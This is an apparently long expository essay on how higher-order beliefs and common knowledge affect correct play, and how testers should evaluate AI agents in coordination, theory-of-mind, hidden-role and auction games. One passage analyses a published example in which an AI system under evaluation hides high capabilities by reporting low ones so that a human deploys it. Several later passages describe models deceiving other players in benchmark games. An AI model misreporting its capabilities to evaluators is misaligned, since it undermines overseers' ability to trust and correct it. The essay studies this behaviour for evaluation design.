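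But suppose Omar calls heads when he holds A and tails when he holds B. If Ruth holds A, his call is right with probability 2/3 whichever slip he has, so her bet is worth 2/3, which is more than 0.6. If she holds B, his call is right with probability 1/3, so she takes the 0.6. Omar has no reason to change his calls, so this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, he reverses his calls and Ruth bets when she holds B.

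Omar is indifferent, but in a similar example from Ely and Pęski (2006), *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, both players have a lot at stake. The state is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each player chooses a, b or a safe action c that pays 0. A player who chooses a or b gains 1 if both choose the same letter when the state is +1, or if one chooses a and the other b when it is −1, and loses 10 otherwise. Without private information, a player who chooses a or b can expect at best ½ × 1 + ½ × (−10) = −4.5, so both choose c. Suppose instead that each player has a private number, +1 or −1, and the product of the two numbers is the state. Neither player can learn anything about the state from their own number alone, but if players with +1 choose a and players with −1 choose b, both gain 1 every time.

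A natural reply is to count the slips among the facts. Ruth's first-order belief would then cover both the coin and Omar's slip, and the two versions would have different hierarchies. Ely and Pęski reject this as a general solution because types are often only a modeller's labels, which mean nothing to the players. It would also separate types that behave identically in every game. But the reply seems right when a tester has handed out real slips, since a slip is then a fact like any other.

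Dekel and Siniscalchi make the same distinction. They accept that two types with the same belief hierarchy can differ in the hard information they have received, but not that they can differ when types represent only beliefs.

A test prompt can therefore specify an agent's entire infinite belief hierarchy and still not determine what the agent should do. An example is "You and Omar both put heads at one half, and this is common knowledge." To determine the agent's choice, the prompt would also have to describe any other private information and how it relates to the coin, or say that there is none.

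### What the hierarchy settles

Some predictions depend only on the belief hierarchy. An analyst can find them by deleting actions in rounds. The first round deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the opponent. Each later round deletes every action that is a best response only if the opponent might take a deleted action, until no more can be deleted. The remaining actions are *rationalizable*. In the investment game with independent types, the first round deletes investing for L types. An H type can then expect the other player to invest with a probability of at most 0.5, which is below the 2/3 needed, so the second round deletes investing for H types too. With the correlated table, both actions survive for an H type.

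*Interim correlated rationalizability*, which Dekel and colleagues introduced, applies this procedure to each type and places few limits on what a player may expect. Ruth may expect Omar's call to be connected to the coin in a way that no slip explains. She may even be certain that he will be right, which would make the bet worth 1 to her. Betting and taking the 0.6 therefore both survive, with or without slips. Dekel and colleagues proved that types with the same hierarchy always have the same surviving actions. The first round depends only on first-order beliefs, the second only on second-order beliefs, and so on, so a tester who knows an agent's beliefs up to the second order can run two rounds.

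Ruth may have reason to expect such a connection. Suppose the program that writes Omar's prompt lists the true side of the coin first, and Omar tends to name the first option. He still puts heads at 1/2, but his calls are usually right, and Ruth might suspect this. Dekel and Siniscalchi consider beliefs like hers sensible if the model may have left something out, but if it is complete, one might want to exclude them. The stricter *interim independent rationalizability* excludes them by requiring that Omar's call have no further connection to the coin once his type is given. Without slips, it allows only taking the 0.6. The bet is defensible unless the tester controls everything the agents see and has told them so, in which case the tester can use the stricter standard and count the bet as a mistake.

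Ely and Pęski worked out what a hierarchy must include to determine the answer under the stricter standard. Their idea is to ask what Ruth would believe about the coin if she learned Omar's type. With slips, her belief would move to 2/3 or 1/3, which she considers equally likely, while without slips it would stay at 1/2. A hierarchy built on such conditional beliefs, which they call a Δ-hierarchy, therefore distinguishes the two versions. They proved that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every two-player game exactly when they have the same Δ-hierarchy.

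Even a player's Δ-hierarchy does not pick out an equilibrium. Ruth has the same Δ-hierarchy whether she holds A or B, yet she bets only with A in one equilibrium and only with B in the other. To say which she should do, a tester must also specify how Omar calls.

### Stopping at a finite level

AI agents that plan around other agents cannot compute with an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Researchers who build them usually start with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which models a single agent acting repeatedly in a world it cannot fully see. The model specifies the possible states of the world, how actions change them, what the agent may observe and what rewards it receives. The agent updates its belief about the state by Bayes' rule, and a solution gives the best action for each belief.

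In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time and from the other side otherwise. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. After one growl, it is 85 per cent sure, and opening the door on the opposite side has an expected payoff of −6.5. After two growls from the same side, it is 97 per cent sure and should open the opposite door.

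*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds a second agent. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If the other agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the listener's confidence is back at 85 per cent. Creaking doors are a clue to what the other agent did, but they are unreliable too. The listener can do better by considering what the other agent has probably heard, and so whether it was confident enough to open a door.

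An ordinary POMDP treats the other agent as random noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive POMDP* instead gives the agent beliefs about both the state of the world and the other agent, whose own beliefs and preferences may be part of the description. To keep this computable, they build it up from the bottom. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the state and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it faces, a level-2 agent considers agents up to level 1, and so on. (Economists use related *level-k* models to describe how people reason.)

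After each move, the agent predicts what the other agent did under each description it considers possible. It works out how the state may have changed and gives more weight to possibilities that fit its own observation. It must also update its estimate of the other agent's beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to everything the other might have heard. The calculation repeats at each lower level until it reaches level 0.

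The number of POMDPs the agent must solve grows exponentially with the number of levels. With M descriptions at each of l levels, it is on the order of Mˡ, or about a thousand for ten descriptions and three levels. When the number of moves is unlimited, no algorithm can find the exact solution in every case, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that approximations improve at a guaranteed rate. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation by using random samples.

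An interactive POMDP specifies how an agent should respond to what it expects, so it avoids the problem of choosing among several equilibria. But a tester has to justify the assumption about how level-0 players behave, because it can determine the answer. In the investment game, if an H-type agent at level 1 assumes that level-0 players invest at random half the time, investing has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the agent abstains, as do H types at every higher level. If it assumes instead that level-0 H types always invest, the expected payoff is 0.4, and H types invest at every level.

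Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also point out that an agent reasoning at any finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. An agent that reasons one level deeper than the tester's reference could therefore appear to make mistakes when it is playing better.

### Agents that disagree about the game

Players may also be wrong about which game they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes an example in which an AI system is under evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it reports one or the other. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The system's payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

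The human can see the true capabilities and is testing for honesty. The system believes that the human sees only the report and is testing for dangerous capabilities, with a payoff of 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. It also believes that all this is common knowledge.

In the game the system imagines, it can always report low capabilities. The human would then expect a payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from deploying, and would deploy. In the real game, the human sees a highly capable system report low capabilities and refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, so a tester who solved only one of them would not predict it.

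No common prior can produce these beliefs. The system is certain of the imagined game whichever game is real, so a common prior would have to give the real game zero probability, and the human then could not be certain of the real game.

A *multi-agent influence diagram* represents a game as a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show what affects what and what each agent sees before deciding. Foxabbott and colleagues extend it to a collection of diagrams, one of which is the true game. Each diagram comes with every agent's beliefs about which diagram is correct. The collection can describe beliefs about beliefs to any depth, and it needs no common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues say that, unlike interactive POMDPs, it lets agents disagree about the structure of the game as well as about each other.

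They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists if everything is finite and agents remember what they have seen and done. But they consider this equilibrium too permissive. The human is certain of the real game, so any behaviour in the imagined game, even random, counts as a best response. The system may then expect the human to act at random, although it believes the human is rational and shares its view of the game.

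Their alternative resembles the finite levels of an interactive POMDP. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and solves an ordinary decision problem. An agent at the next depth responds to that solution, and so on up to the real game. This requires beliefs of finite depth and an assumption about how others behave at depth 0, but every agent then responds rationally to what it believes.

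The example also shows why a tester should find out what an agent believes about the test. A system that hides high capabilities in this example has reasoned correctly from a false belief about the evaluation. In the nine cases out of ten where its capabilities are low, the same strategy produces an honest report, and the human deploys the system without learning that it misunderstood the game.

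## When who knows what changes the right action

The AI system in the deployment example went wrong because it had a false belief about what the human knew. But even when no player has a false belief, the right action can depend on how many levels of "she knows that he knows" the players have reached. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how strong this dependence can be.

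### The email game

Ruth and Omar can each invest in a joint project or abstain. The project is good or bad with equal probability. Abstaining pays 0. In the version that Manea uses, investing pays as follows:

| | The other invests | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in a good project | +2/5 | −3/5 |
| Invest in a bad project | −2/5 | −7/5 |

Only Ruth learns whether the project is good. If it is bad, her computer sends nothing. If it is good, her computer automatically emails Omar's, his confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a probability of 1/2 of being lost. Each player then sees the total number of messages their own computer has sent and received, and chooses without further contact.

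Suppose first that the project is good and that this is common knowledge. A player who thinks the other will abstain with probability q expects a payoff of (1 − q) × 2/5 + q × (−3/5) = 2/5 − q from investing, so investing is worthwhile only if q is below 2/5. Both players investing is an equilibrium, and so is both abstaining.

With emails instead of common knowledge, these are the most likely outcomes:

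| What happens | Ruth's count | Omar's count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is bad | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Message 1 gets lost | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Message 2 gets lost | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Message 3 gets lost | 3 | 2 | 1/16 |
| Message 4 gets lost | 3 | 4 | 1/32 |

If the project is bad, Ruth abstains, since investing would lose money whatever Omar did.

If Omar's count is 0, the project is bad with probability ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3. Even if he were certain that Ruth would invest, his expected payoff from investing would be 2/3 × (−2/5) + 1/3 × 2/5 = −2/15, so he abstains.

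If Ruth's count is 1, she knows that the project is good but has had no confirmation. Either her message or Omar's reply got lost. The probability that it was her message is ¼ / (¼ + ⅛) = 2/3, and in that case Omar's count is 0 and he abstains. Since 2/3 is more than 2/5, Ruth abstains too.

If Omar's count is 2, he knows that the project is good and that Ruth knows it. But his confirmation got lost with probability ⅛ / (⅛ + 1/16) = 2/3, in which case Ruth's count is 1 and she abstains. So Omar abstains too.

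The same argument applies to every higher count. A player with a count of ten knows that the project is good, knows that the other player knows, and so on for ten levels. But that player still assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other having a count of nine, and a player with a count of nine abstains, so neither player ever invests, however many messages arrive.

A more reliable network doesn't help. If each message gets lost with probability ε, a player whose last message went unanswered believes there is a 1/(2 − ε) chance that this message was lost. That chance is always more than a half, because a reply can only get lost if the message before it arrived. Even if only one message in a million gets lost, the chance stays above 2/5 and both players abstain.

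Manea also reverses the example by making the alternative to a good project an excellent one. An excellent project pays each player 6/5 if both invest, and pays 1/5 to a player who invests alone. Ruth always invests in an excellent project, and her computer sends messages only if the project is good. If Omar receives no message, he thinks the project is excellent with probability 2/3, so he expects at least 2/3 × 6/5 + 1/3 × (−3/5) = 3/5 from investing. With a count of 1, Ruth therefore thinks that Omar will invest with probability at least 2/3, which makes investing worth at least 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15 to her. The same argument applies to each higher count, as before, but this time both players always invest.

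A player with a count of ten must abstain in one game and invest in the other, although in both games the player knows that the project is good and has ten levels of knowledge about it. The games differ only in what the project could have been instead, a case the player already knows did not happen. The prompt "the project is good, and you have exchanged ten confirmations" therefore does not determine the correct action, and the tester must also describe the case that did not happen. The loss rate can matter too. In the reversed game, investing is the only rational choice when more than a third of messages get lost, but below that rate a player with any messages could rationally choose either action.

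### The structure theorem

The economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that this sensitivity is general. Their theorem concerns interim correlated rationalizability, the procedure that deletes actions in rounds and depends only on a player's belief hierarchy. As Manea presents it, the theorem requires that, for every action, some possible facts would make that action the best choice whatever the others did. Then, for any type and any action that survives the procedure for that type, there are other types, with beliefs arbitrarily close to the first type's at every level up to any chosen height, for which that action is the *only* survivor.

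When it is common knowledge that the project is good, both investing and abstaining are rationalizable. The email game has types whose beliefs come ever closer to this common knowledge but who must abstain, while the reversed game has types whose beliefs come just as close but who must invest. The proof of the theorem constructs similar sequences of types for games in general.

This is a problem for any rule that picks one action when several survive. Suppose a tester decides that agents should play the most profitable equilibrium, so an agent should invest when the project is commonly known to be good. The rule would give the wrong answer for agents whose beliefs differ from common knowledge only at the hundredth level, a difference no questionnaire could detect. Manea concludes that the full set of surviving actions is the only prediction robust to small errors about higher-order beliefs.

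An earlier result by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris is more encouraging. If only one action survives deletion for a type, it is also the only one that survives for all types with sufficiently similar beliefs. In the earlier investment game, an L type abstains regardless of anyone's beliefs, and when the types are independent, an H type abstains after two rounds of deletion. A tester can rely on those answers without knowing third-order beliefs. In the email game, by contrast, a player with a count of ten needs eleven rounds to reach the answer. Counting the rounds takes little work and shows how much a reference answer depends on beliefs that nobody has measured.

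### Global games

In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied a more natural kind of uncertainty. In their *global games*, players receive slightly inaccurate private estimates of the payoffs. One example uses the payoffs of the email game, but the project's value θ can be any number in a wide range, all equally likely. An investor gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. Ruth and Omar each see an estimate of θ with a small, independent random error.

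A player whose estimate is below 0 expects to lose by investing, and so abstains. If a player's estimate is exactly 0, the other player's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other abstains with probability at least 1/2. The player therefore expects at most −1/2 from investing and abstains too, as do players with estimates slightly above 0. The same reasoning applies at any cutoff c below 1/2. If everyone with an estimate below c abstains, a player at c expects at most c − 1/2 from investing, which is negative, so the cutoff can rise until it reaches 1/2.

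A matching argument works downward from high estimates. A player with an estimate above 1 invests even if the other is sure to abstain. If everyone above d invests, a player at d expects at least d − 1/2 from investing, which is positive when d is above 1/2. The two cutoffs therefore meet at 1/2, and the only remaining strategy is to invest if the estimate is above 1/2 and abstain if it is below. This holds however small the errors are. But if θ were common knowledge, both players investing and both abstaining would be equilibria at every value between 0 and 1.

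For a project worth 2/5, players should abstain in the global game and the original email game, but not in the reversed email game. So the choice between two equilibria depends on which kind of small uncertainty the modeller adds, as the structure theorem implies. The threshold also depends on the players' estimates being precise relative to public information, because a sufficiently precise public forecast can bring back several equilibria.

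Global games are useful for testing because they predict a specific number, the estimate at which an agent should begin to invest. The tester can give an agent many different estimates and find the point at which it actually begins. An agent that switches at 0.3 takes more risk than it should under the theory, and the gap between 0.3 and the predicted threshold measures how far it departs. The tester can then change the cost of being the only one to invest, work out the new threshold and see whether the agent's switching point moves with it.

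In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels ran this kind of test on people. They gave groups a choice between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough others chose it. In some groups, everyone was publicly told the exact state of the game, while in others each person had a private estimate. Most people used a threshold in both conditions, although the theory predicts a unique threshold only for private estimates. Public information made people more willing to choose the risky option, and their thresholds moved with the payoffs in the direction the theory predicts. The difference between public and private information therefore affected people's choices, but less than the theory predicts.

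People respond more strongly when the choice turns on whether knowledge is public at all. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues cast volunteers as a butcher and a baker who could earn more by working together, but only if both tried to. Either a messenger told a player privately about the opportunity, sometimes adding what the other player had heard, or a loudspeaker announced it to both. Volunteers tried to work together most often after the loudspeaker announcement, and messages about what the partner knew were a poor substitute. That fits the idea that an extra level of knowledge can't replace common knowledge, but it doesn't show that people follow Rubinstein's induction, since they may simply treat a public announcement as a signal to go ahead.

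### Whether the standard is fair

Rubinstein didn't expect people to follow the theory. He thought that someone who saw 17 messages on the screen would go ahead, and he suspected that the theory goes wrong because it uses mathematical induction, which people do not use when they reason about each other. An agent with limited memory and computing power might be excused for the same reason. It seems too strict to fail an agent for ignoring the eleventh step of an argument about an outcome that both players know did not occur.

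One reply is that limited computation doesn't excuse the agent, because the argument is short. The agent only needs to notice that every step is the same, so it doesn't have to keep track of ten nested beliefs. A language model that can write a proof by induction can solve the email game in a few lines, and it may have seen the solution in its training data.

But it may be a good excuse for the agent's *partner*, and the right action depends on what the partner does. Suppose that a level-0 player in the original email game invests whenever he or she knows that the project is good, which means at any count of 1 or more. A level-1 player with a count of 1 thinks the other probably has a count of 0, and abstains. With a count of 2 or more, the other must have at least 1, so the level-1 player invests. By the same reasoning, a level-2 player invests from a count of 3 and a level-3 player from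 a count of 4. If Omar is a level-3 player and Ruth has a count of 7, she knows that his is 6 or 8 and that he will invest either way. Investing is worth 2/5 to her, and equilibrium play throws this away. (The result depends on the assumption about level 0, as it did in interactive POMDPs. If level-0 players toss a coin, the other abstains with probability 1/2, which is above 2/5, so players at every higher level abstain.)

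Tomasz Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) makes the general point that if players reason only to a limited depth, their choices do not depend on beliefs beyond that depth, and the extreme sensitivity disappears. This seems the best reason not to use the equilibrium of the email game as a universal standard. The equilibrium is the correct answer for an agent whose partner also completes the induction, expects the agent to do so, and so on.

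Both players can earn more by departing from the reference equilibrium. Suppose messages get lost 1 per cent of the time and both players invest whenever their count is 2 or more. When the project is good, Ruth earns 0.392 on average and Omar 0.386, out of a possible 0.4. Two players who follow the equilibrium earn nothing. But if Omar's count is exactly 2, he should think that Ruth has a count of 1 with probability 0.5025, so investing loses him about a tenth of a point on average. He would do better to wait for a count of 4, after which Ruth should wait for 5, and so on until neither invests at any count. A tester who scores each decision will therefore mark down Omar's choice at 2, while one who scores total earnings will prefer these agents to perfect reasoners.

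Defenders of the standard can answer that the sensitivity reflects a real feature of communication. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989 that the right approximation to common knowledge is *common p-belief*, in which everyone gives an event a probability of at least p, everyone gives at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. Suppose a loudspeaker announces every good project and each player independently hears it 99 per cent of the time. Someone who hears it thinks the other heard it too with probability 0.99. If players invest when they hear it, a player who hears it expects investing to be worth 2/5 − 0.01 = 0.39. One unreliable announcement therefore supports cooperation, while a hundred emailed confirmations do not, because the last sender always has substantial doubt about the other's message count. An agent that treats ten confirmations as better than one announcement has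 missed this difference.

To make the test fair, the tester can keep the same game but tell the agent what to assume about Omar. The prompt could state that Omar invests whenever his count is at least 4, or that he is a program that carries out the full induction. Either assumption determines the correct action for any count. If the prompt doesn't specify how Omar reasons, the tester should count an action as an error only if no reasonable view of him could justify it. The tester would then mark investing in a bad project as wrong but accept investing after 17 messages.

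### Matching words with a partner

In July 2026, Rocca and colleagues, a team at Google, published a test that varies who knows what, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompts change what the players know about each other:

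| Who knows the partner's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim at the tailor's profession, so the tailor must adapt |
| Neither | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Each of 14 models played ten scenarios under all three conditions with three styles of prompt, for a total of 90 games per model. The models were told to give the word alone, to reason step by step, or to think about what the other player knew.

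Two players choosing at random would match on the expected word in 1 game out of 16, and on any word in 1 out of 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word almost every time, whether both players knew or only one did. Most other models matched on it in fewer than half of their games when both players knew, and in 20 to 30 per cent when only one did. When neither knew, most models matched on it in 10 to 30 per cent of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and in close to none with the other prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in that case without the prompt about the other player's knowledge.

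All four words are equilibria in all three conditions, because if the surgeon is going to choose "fabric", the tailor's best response is "fabric", and the same is true of every other word. The expected word is the one that stands out to both players. The economist Thomas Schelling described such *focal points* in 1960, after asking people where they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. Payoffs and beliefs alone don't determine a focal point, so naming one is a prediction about what people or models will find obvious.

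When neither player knows the other's profession, the prediction is open to doubt because the list hints at both professions. A tailor who sees "scalpel" may guess that the partner is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" may guess that the partner is a tailor. "Stitches" is then a sensible choice for both. Even to players who don't guess the professions, "stitches" stands out as the word that links "scalpel" and "fabric", just as "bicycle" stands out as the unrelated word. Rocca and colleagues count a match on "stitches" in this condition as accidental, though the players would have won.

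The paper also treats who knows what as common knowledge in all conditions, but the prompts state only a few levels of it. In the one-sided condition, the surgeon is told that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but not that the tailor knows about the surgeon's ignorance. A surgeon who suspects that the tailor hopes for a compromise has some reason to choose "stitches".

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a further advantage because it wrote the scenarios, including which word counted as the shared one. Some of these words are puns, such as "school" for a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher, or "server" for a chef and a software engineer. It was also the only large frontier model among the 14, most of which were open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. The sharp divide between it and the rest may therefore reflect size, familiarity with its own associations, or both. Each combination of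 condition and prompt had only ten games, so a single game moves a score by ten points.

The failures in the one-sided condition are more informative than the totals. A surgeon who considers only surgery still picks "scalpel", so the expected result depends mainly on the tailor. Rocca and colleagues found that the tailor was usually the one who failed, by choosing "fabric" or "stitches". One model playing the tailor wrote "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon", although the prompt had said that the surgeon did not know. It then chose "fabric". This was a mistake regardless of any argument about focal points, because the model contradicted a stated fact.

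For each failed game, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the errors in the written reasoning. In the one-sided condition, models most often misstated or ignored what the partner knew, and seldom got their own knowledge wrong. When neither player knew, the most common error was choosing their own professional word as if it were obvious to everybody, often while misstating what the partner knew. When both knew, models tended to make strained associations or invent goals, such as being original. The team had not yet measured how well these labels agree with human judgement.

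In many failed games, the model's reasoning correctly described what both players knew. Rocca and colleagues attribute these failures to a weakness in turning inferences into actions. But even two players who understand the situation perfectly can fail to coordinate when several words stand out, so the game's multiple equilibria could also explain the failures. To separate the two explanations, a test could pair the model with a partner programmed to choose the word for the partner's own profession, and tell the model about this rule. The model would then have only one best response.

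Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced matches on unexpected words but raised matches on the expected word only for the more capable models. This agrees with *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, which finds that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither greater size nor the usual reasoning prompts reliably help.

### What nested questions measure

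A more direct way to test higher-order beliefs is to ask about them. Benchmarks do this with stories and questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This question has four levels, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines the answer at every level, which is where the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* proposes to measure a question by its *effective order*, the number of different events in the story that determine where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on up to the full question. The effective order is one if all four watched the last move together, and four if each level depends on a different event.

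By this measure, most of the highest-order questions in three well-known benchmarks fall short of their labelled order. Only 36.2 per cent reach it in ToMi, 6.6 per cent in ExploreToM and 2.5 per cent in Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have an average effective order of 2.07. In 85 per cent of them, the correct answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual final location, so a model could be right by accident. The audit also found inconsistent official answers in Hi-ToM, which prints each question twice with different instructions. The two copies have different answers for 55 of its 120 fourth-order questions.

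HOPTOM, the benchmark that accompanies the audit, fixes who sees what before anyone writes the story, so that each level depends on a separate event. The percentages below are for models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning:

| Order of the question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
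| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

With their reasoning modes on, the same four models averaged 60.5 per cent at fourth order and 57.9 per cent at fifth. The low scores in the table therefore reflect what a model can do without extended reasoning more than what it can work out with it. An agent in a game usually has time to reason, so tests should allow for that.

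People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot, they answered 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions correctly, against 41.7 per cent of control questions that had as many levels but allowed a shortcut. Part of their difficulty was memory, because they could not reread the stories. The gap still suggests that some earlier evidence of deep nested reasoning in humans came from shortcuts.

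Many of the models' errors came from following the chain of beliefs only part of the way. At fourth order, 75 per cent of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, both open models, were correct answers to a shallower question, one with fewer levels of belief. The researchers then blocked the models' access to individual paragraphs. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question had the largest effect. When a model had answered a shallower question instead, the largest effect usually came from hiding the paragraph that settled that question.

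A remedy called HOPTRACE has the model list who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, then leaves the nested lookup to an ordinary program. With reasoning on, this raised the average score to 83.2 per cent at fourth order and 85.8 per cent at fifth. On a subset of 90 questions, the program scored 73.1 per cent with the models' lists and 100 per cent with correct ones, so the remaining mistakes there came from errors in the models' lists.

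Effective order is a limited measure of reasoning because, as the paper acknowledges, a question can require several events and still allow a shortcut to the answer. HOPTOM's deepest questions tend to depend on the earliest events in the story, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right. This may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. The characters also never hold partial beliefs, such as a probability of 2/3 that the cake is in the crate, whereas the right action in the email game depends on such a probability.

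A model that correctly answers a question about beliefs may still not act on the answer. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues placed agents in a simulated 3D household, where each had private information and could send only limited messages. On the hardest tasks, the seven frontier models they tested in 2026 answered 45 per cent of direct questions about beliefs correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. The team examined a sample of failures by hand and attributed 93 per cent to problems such as withholding information that a partner needed or sending it to the wrong agent.

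### Hidden roles

In games with hidden roles, some players start out knowing more than others, and the players must talk. Avalon, one such game, is often used to test language models, and Avalon-ToM-Bench, published in August 2026, compared 28 models. The version in *AVCORP* (2026) has three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know everyone's side, while the good players know only their own. The players choose teams for a series of quests, and a side wins the game by winning three quests.

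Players can learn different things from the same event. Suppose that an evil team member always sabotages a quest, and that a team of two fails. A good player on that team knows that the other member is evil. A good player outside the team starts with six equally likely pairs of evil players among the other four. The failure rules out only the pair in which neither team member is evil, so each team member is now evil with probability 3/5. The good team member should accuse the other at once, but the outsider cannot tell this accusation from one that an evil team member would make.

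The standard rules add Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. If the good side wins its quests, the evil side can still win the game by identifying Merlin. Merlin therefore risks being identified by making accurate accusations, and has to steer the others without appearing to know too much. *AVCORP* removes this role, and with it the need to hide knowledge while using it. Results from the two versions are not interchangeable, even though both have the same players, quests and sides.

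Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that games with only two sides can be too easy. Every suspicious act points towards the same hidden side, so a model can do well by recognising suspicious language, without considering what the players want. Mittal adds a third faction, the jester, which in games of this kind usually wins by getting voted out. A jester may therefore act suspiciously on purpose, so voting against the most suspicious player can be the wrong action.

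Wins are a poor guide here too. Mirakhor (2026) had models from 21 families play more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a ship's crew. Ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors but not how well they deceived other players. The beliefs the models reported during meetings were well calibrated, which means, for example, that events they gave a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time.

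Current models can play such games with some skill. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had them play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which most players have a special power and evil players know their teammates. Patel describes evil teams that coordinated elaborate bluffs and good teams that pooled their information to expose them, but also weaknesses in long-term planning. The article does not compare this play with computed correct beliefs. Computing them would require knowing how often an evil player makes each possible claim, because the correct belief after a claim depends on how likely good and evil players are to make it.

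## Computing equilibrium play and the beliefs that go with it

An equilibrium specifies every player's complete strategy, so in Blood on the Clocktower it would include how often evil players make each claim. Nobody can compute one for a game that large, with so much conversation, but a tester can solve a simple auction on paper, and an ordinary computer can solve small card games almost exactly.

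### A sealed-bid auction

Ruth and Omar each submit a sealed bid for a painting in a *first-price auction*, where the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. Each bidder knows what the painting is worth to them, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of their own. A bidder with value v who wins with a bid of b gains v − b, and the loser gets 0. Bidding higher therefore raises the chance of winning but reduces the gain from winning.

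Suppose Omar bids half his value. Ruth's bid of b then wins whenever his value is below 2b, which has probability 2b for bids up to ½. Her expected payoff is

2b × (v − b) = 2vb − 2b².

The slope of this expression is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2, so Ruth should also bid half her value. If the painting is worth 0.6 to her, she bids 0.3, wins 60 per cent of the time and expects to gain 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A bid of 0.2 or 0.4 would give her only 0.16. The same holds for Omar, so bidding half is a best response for every type of both players, as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires.

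That argument checks a guess. To derive the rule without one, let β(v) be the unknown bid of a player with value v, and assume that both players use the same rule and that it rises smoothly with v. If Ruth bids as though her value were z, she beats every Omar whose value is below z, so she expects z × (v − β(z)). In equilibrium she can't gain by imitating another type, so this must be highest at z = v. Setting the slope there to zero gives

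v = β(v) + v × β′(v).

The right-hand side is the rate at which v × β(v) grows as v increases. This product starts at 0 and grows at rate v, so it equals v²/2, which gives β(v) = v/2. With n bidders, similar reasoning gives a bid of (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value.

Bidding half her value is also Ruth's best response to many opponents who do not play the equilibrium. If Omar bids any fixed fraction c of his value, from a half up to the whole, Ruth's bid of b wins with probability b/c. Dividing by c changes her expected gain but not which bid is best. An agent that bids 0.3 with a value of 0.6 may therefore expect equilibrium play, or it may think that Omar bids his full value. The tester can distinguish these beliefs by asking the agent for its chance of winning, which is 60 per cent if Omar plays the equilibrium and 30 per cent if he bids his full value.

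### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a poker game in 1950 that is small enough to solve by hand, and researchers still use it to test their methods. Ruth and Omar each put in one coin and receive one card from a three-card deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Ruth acts first and may bet one more coin or check (pass without betting). If she bets, Omar calls or folds. If she checks, Omar may also check, or he may bet, and then Ruth calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

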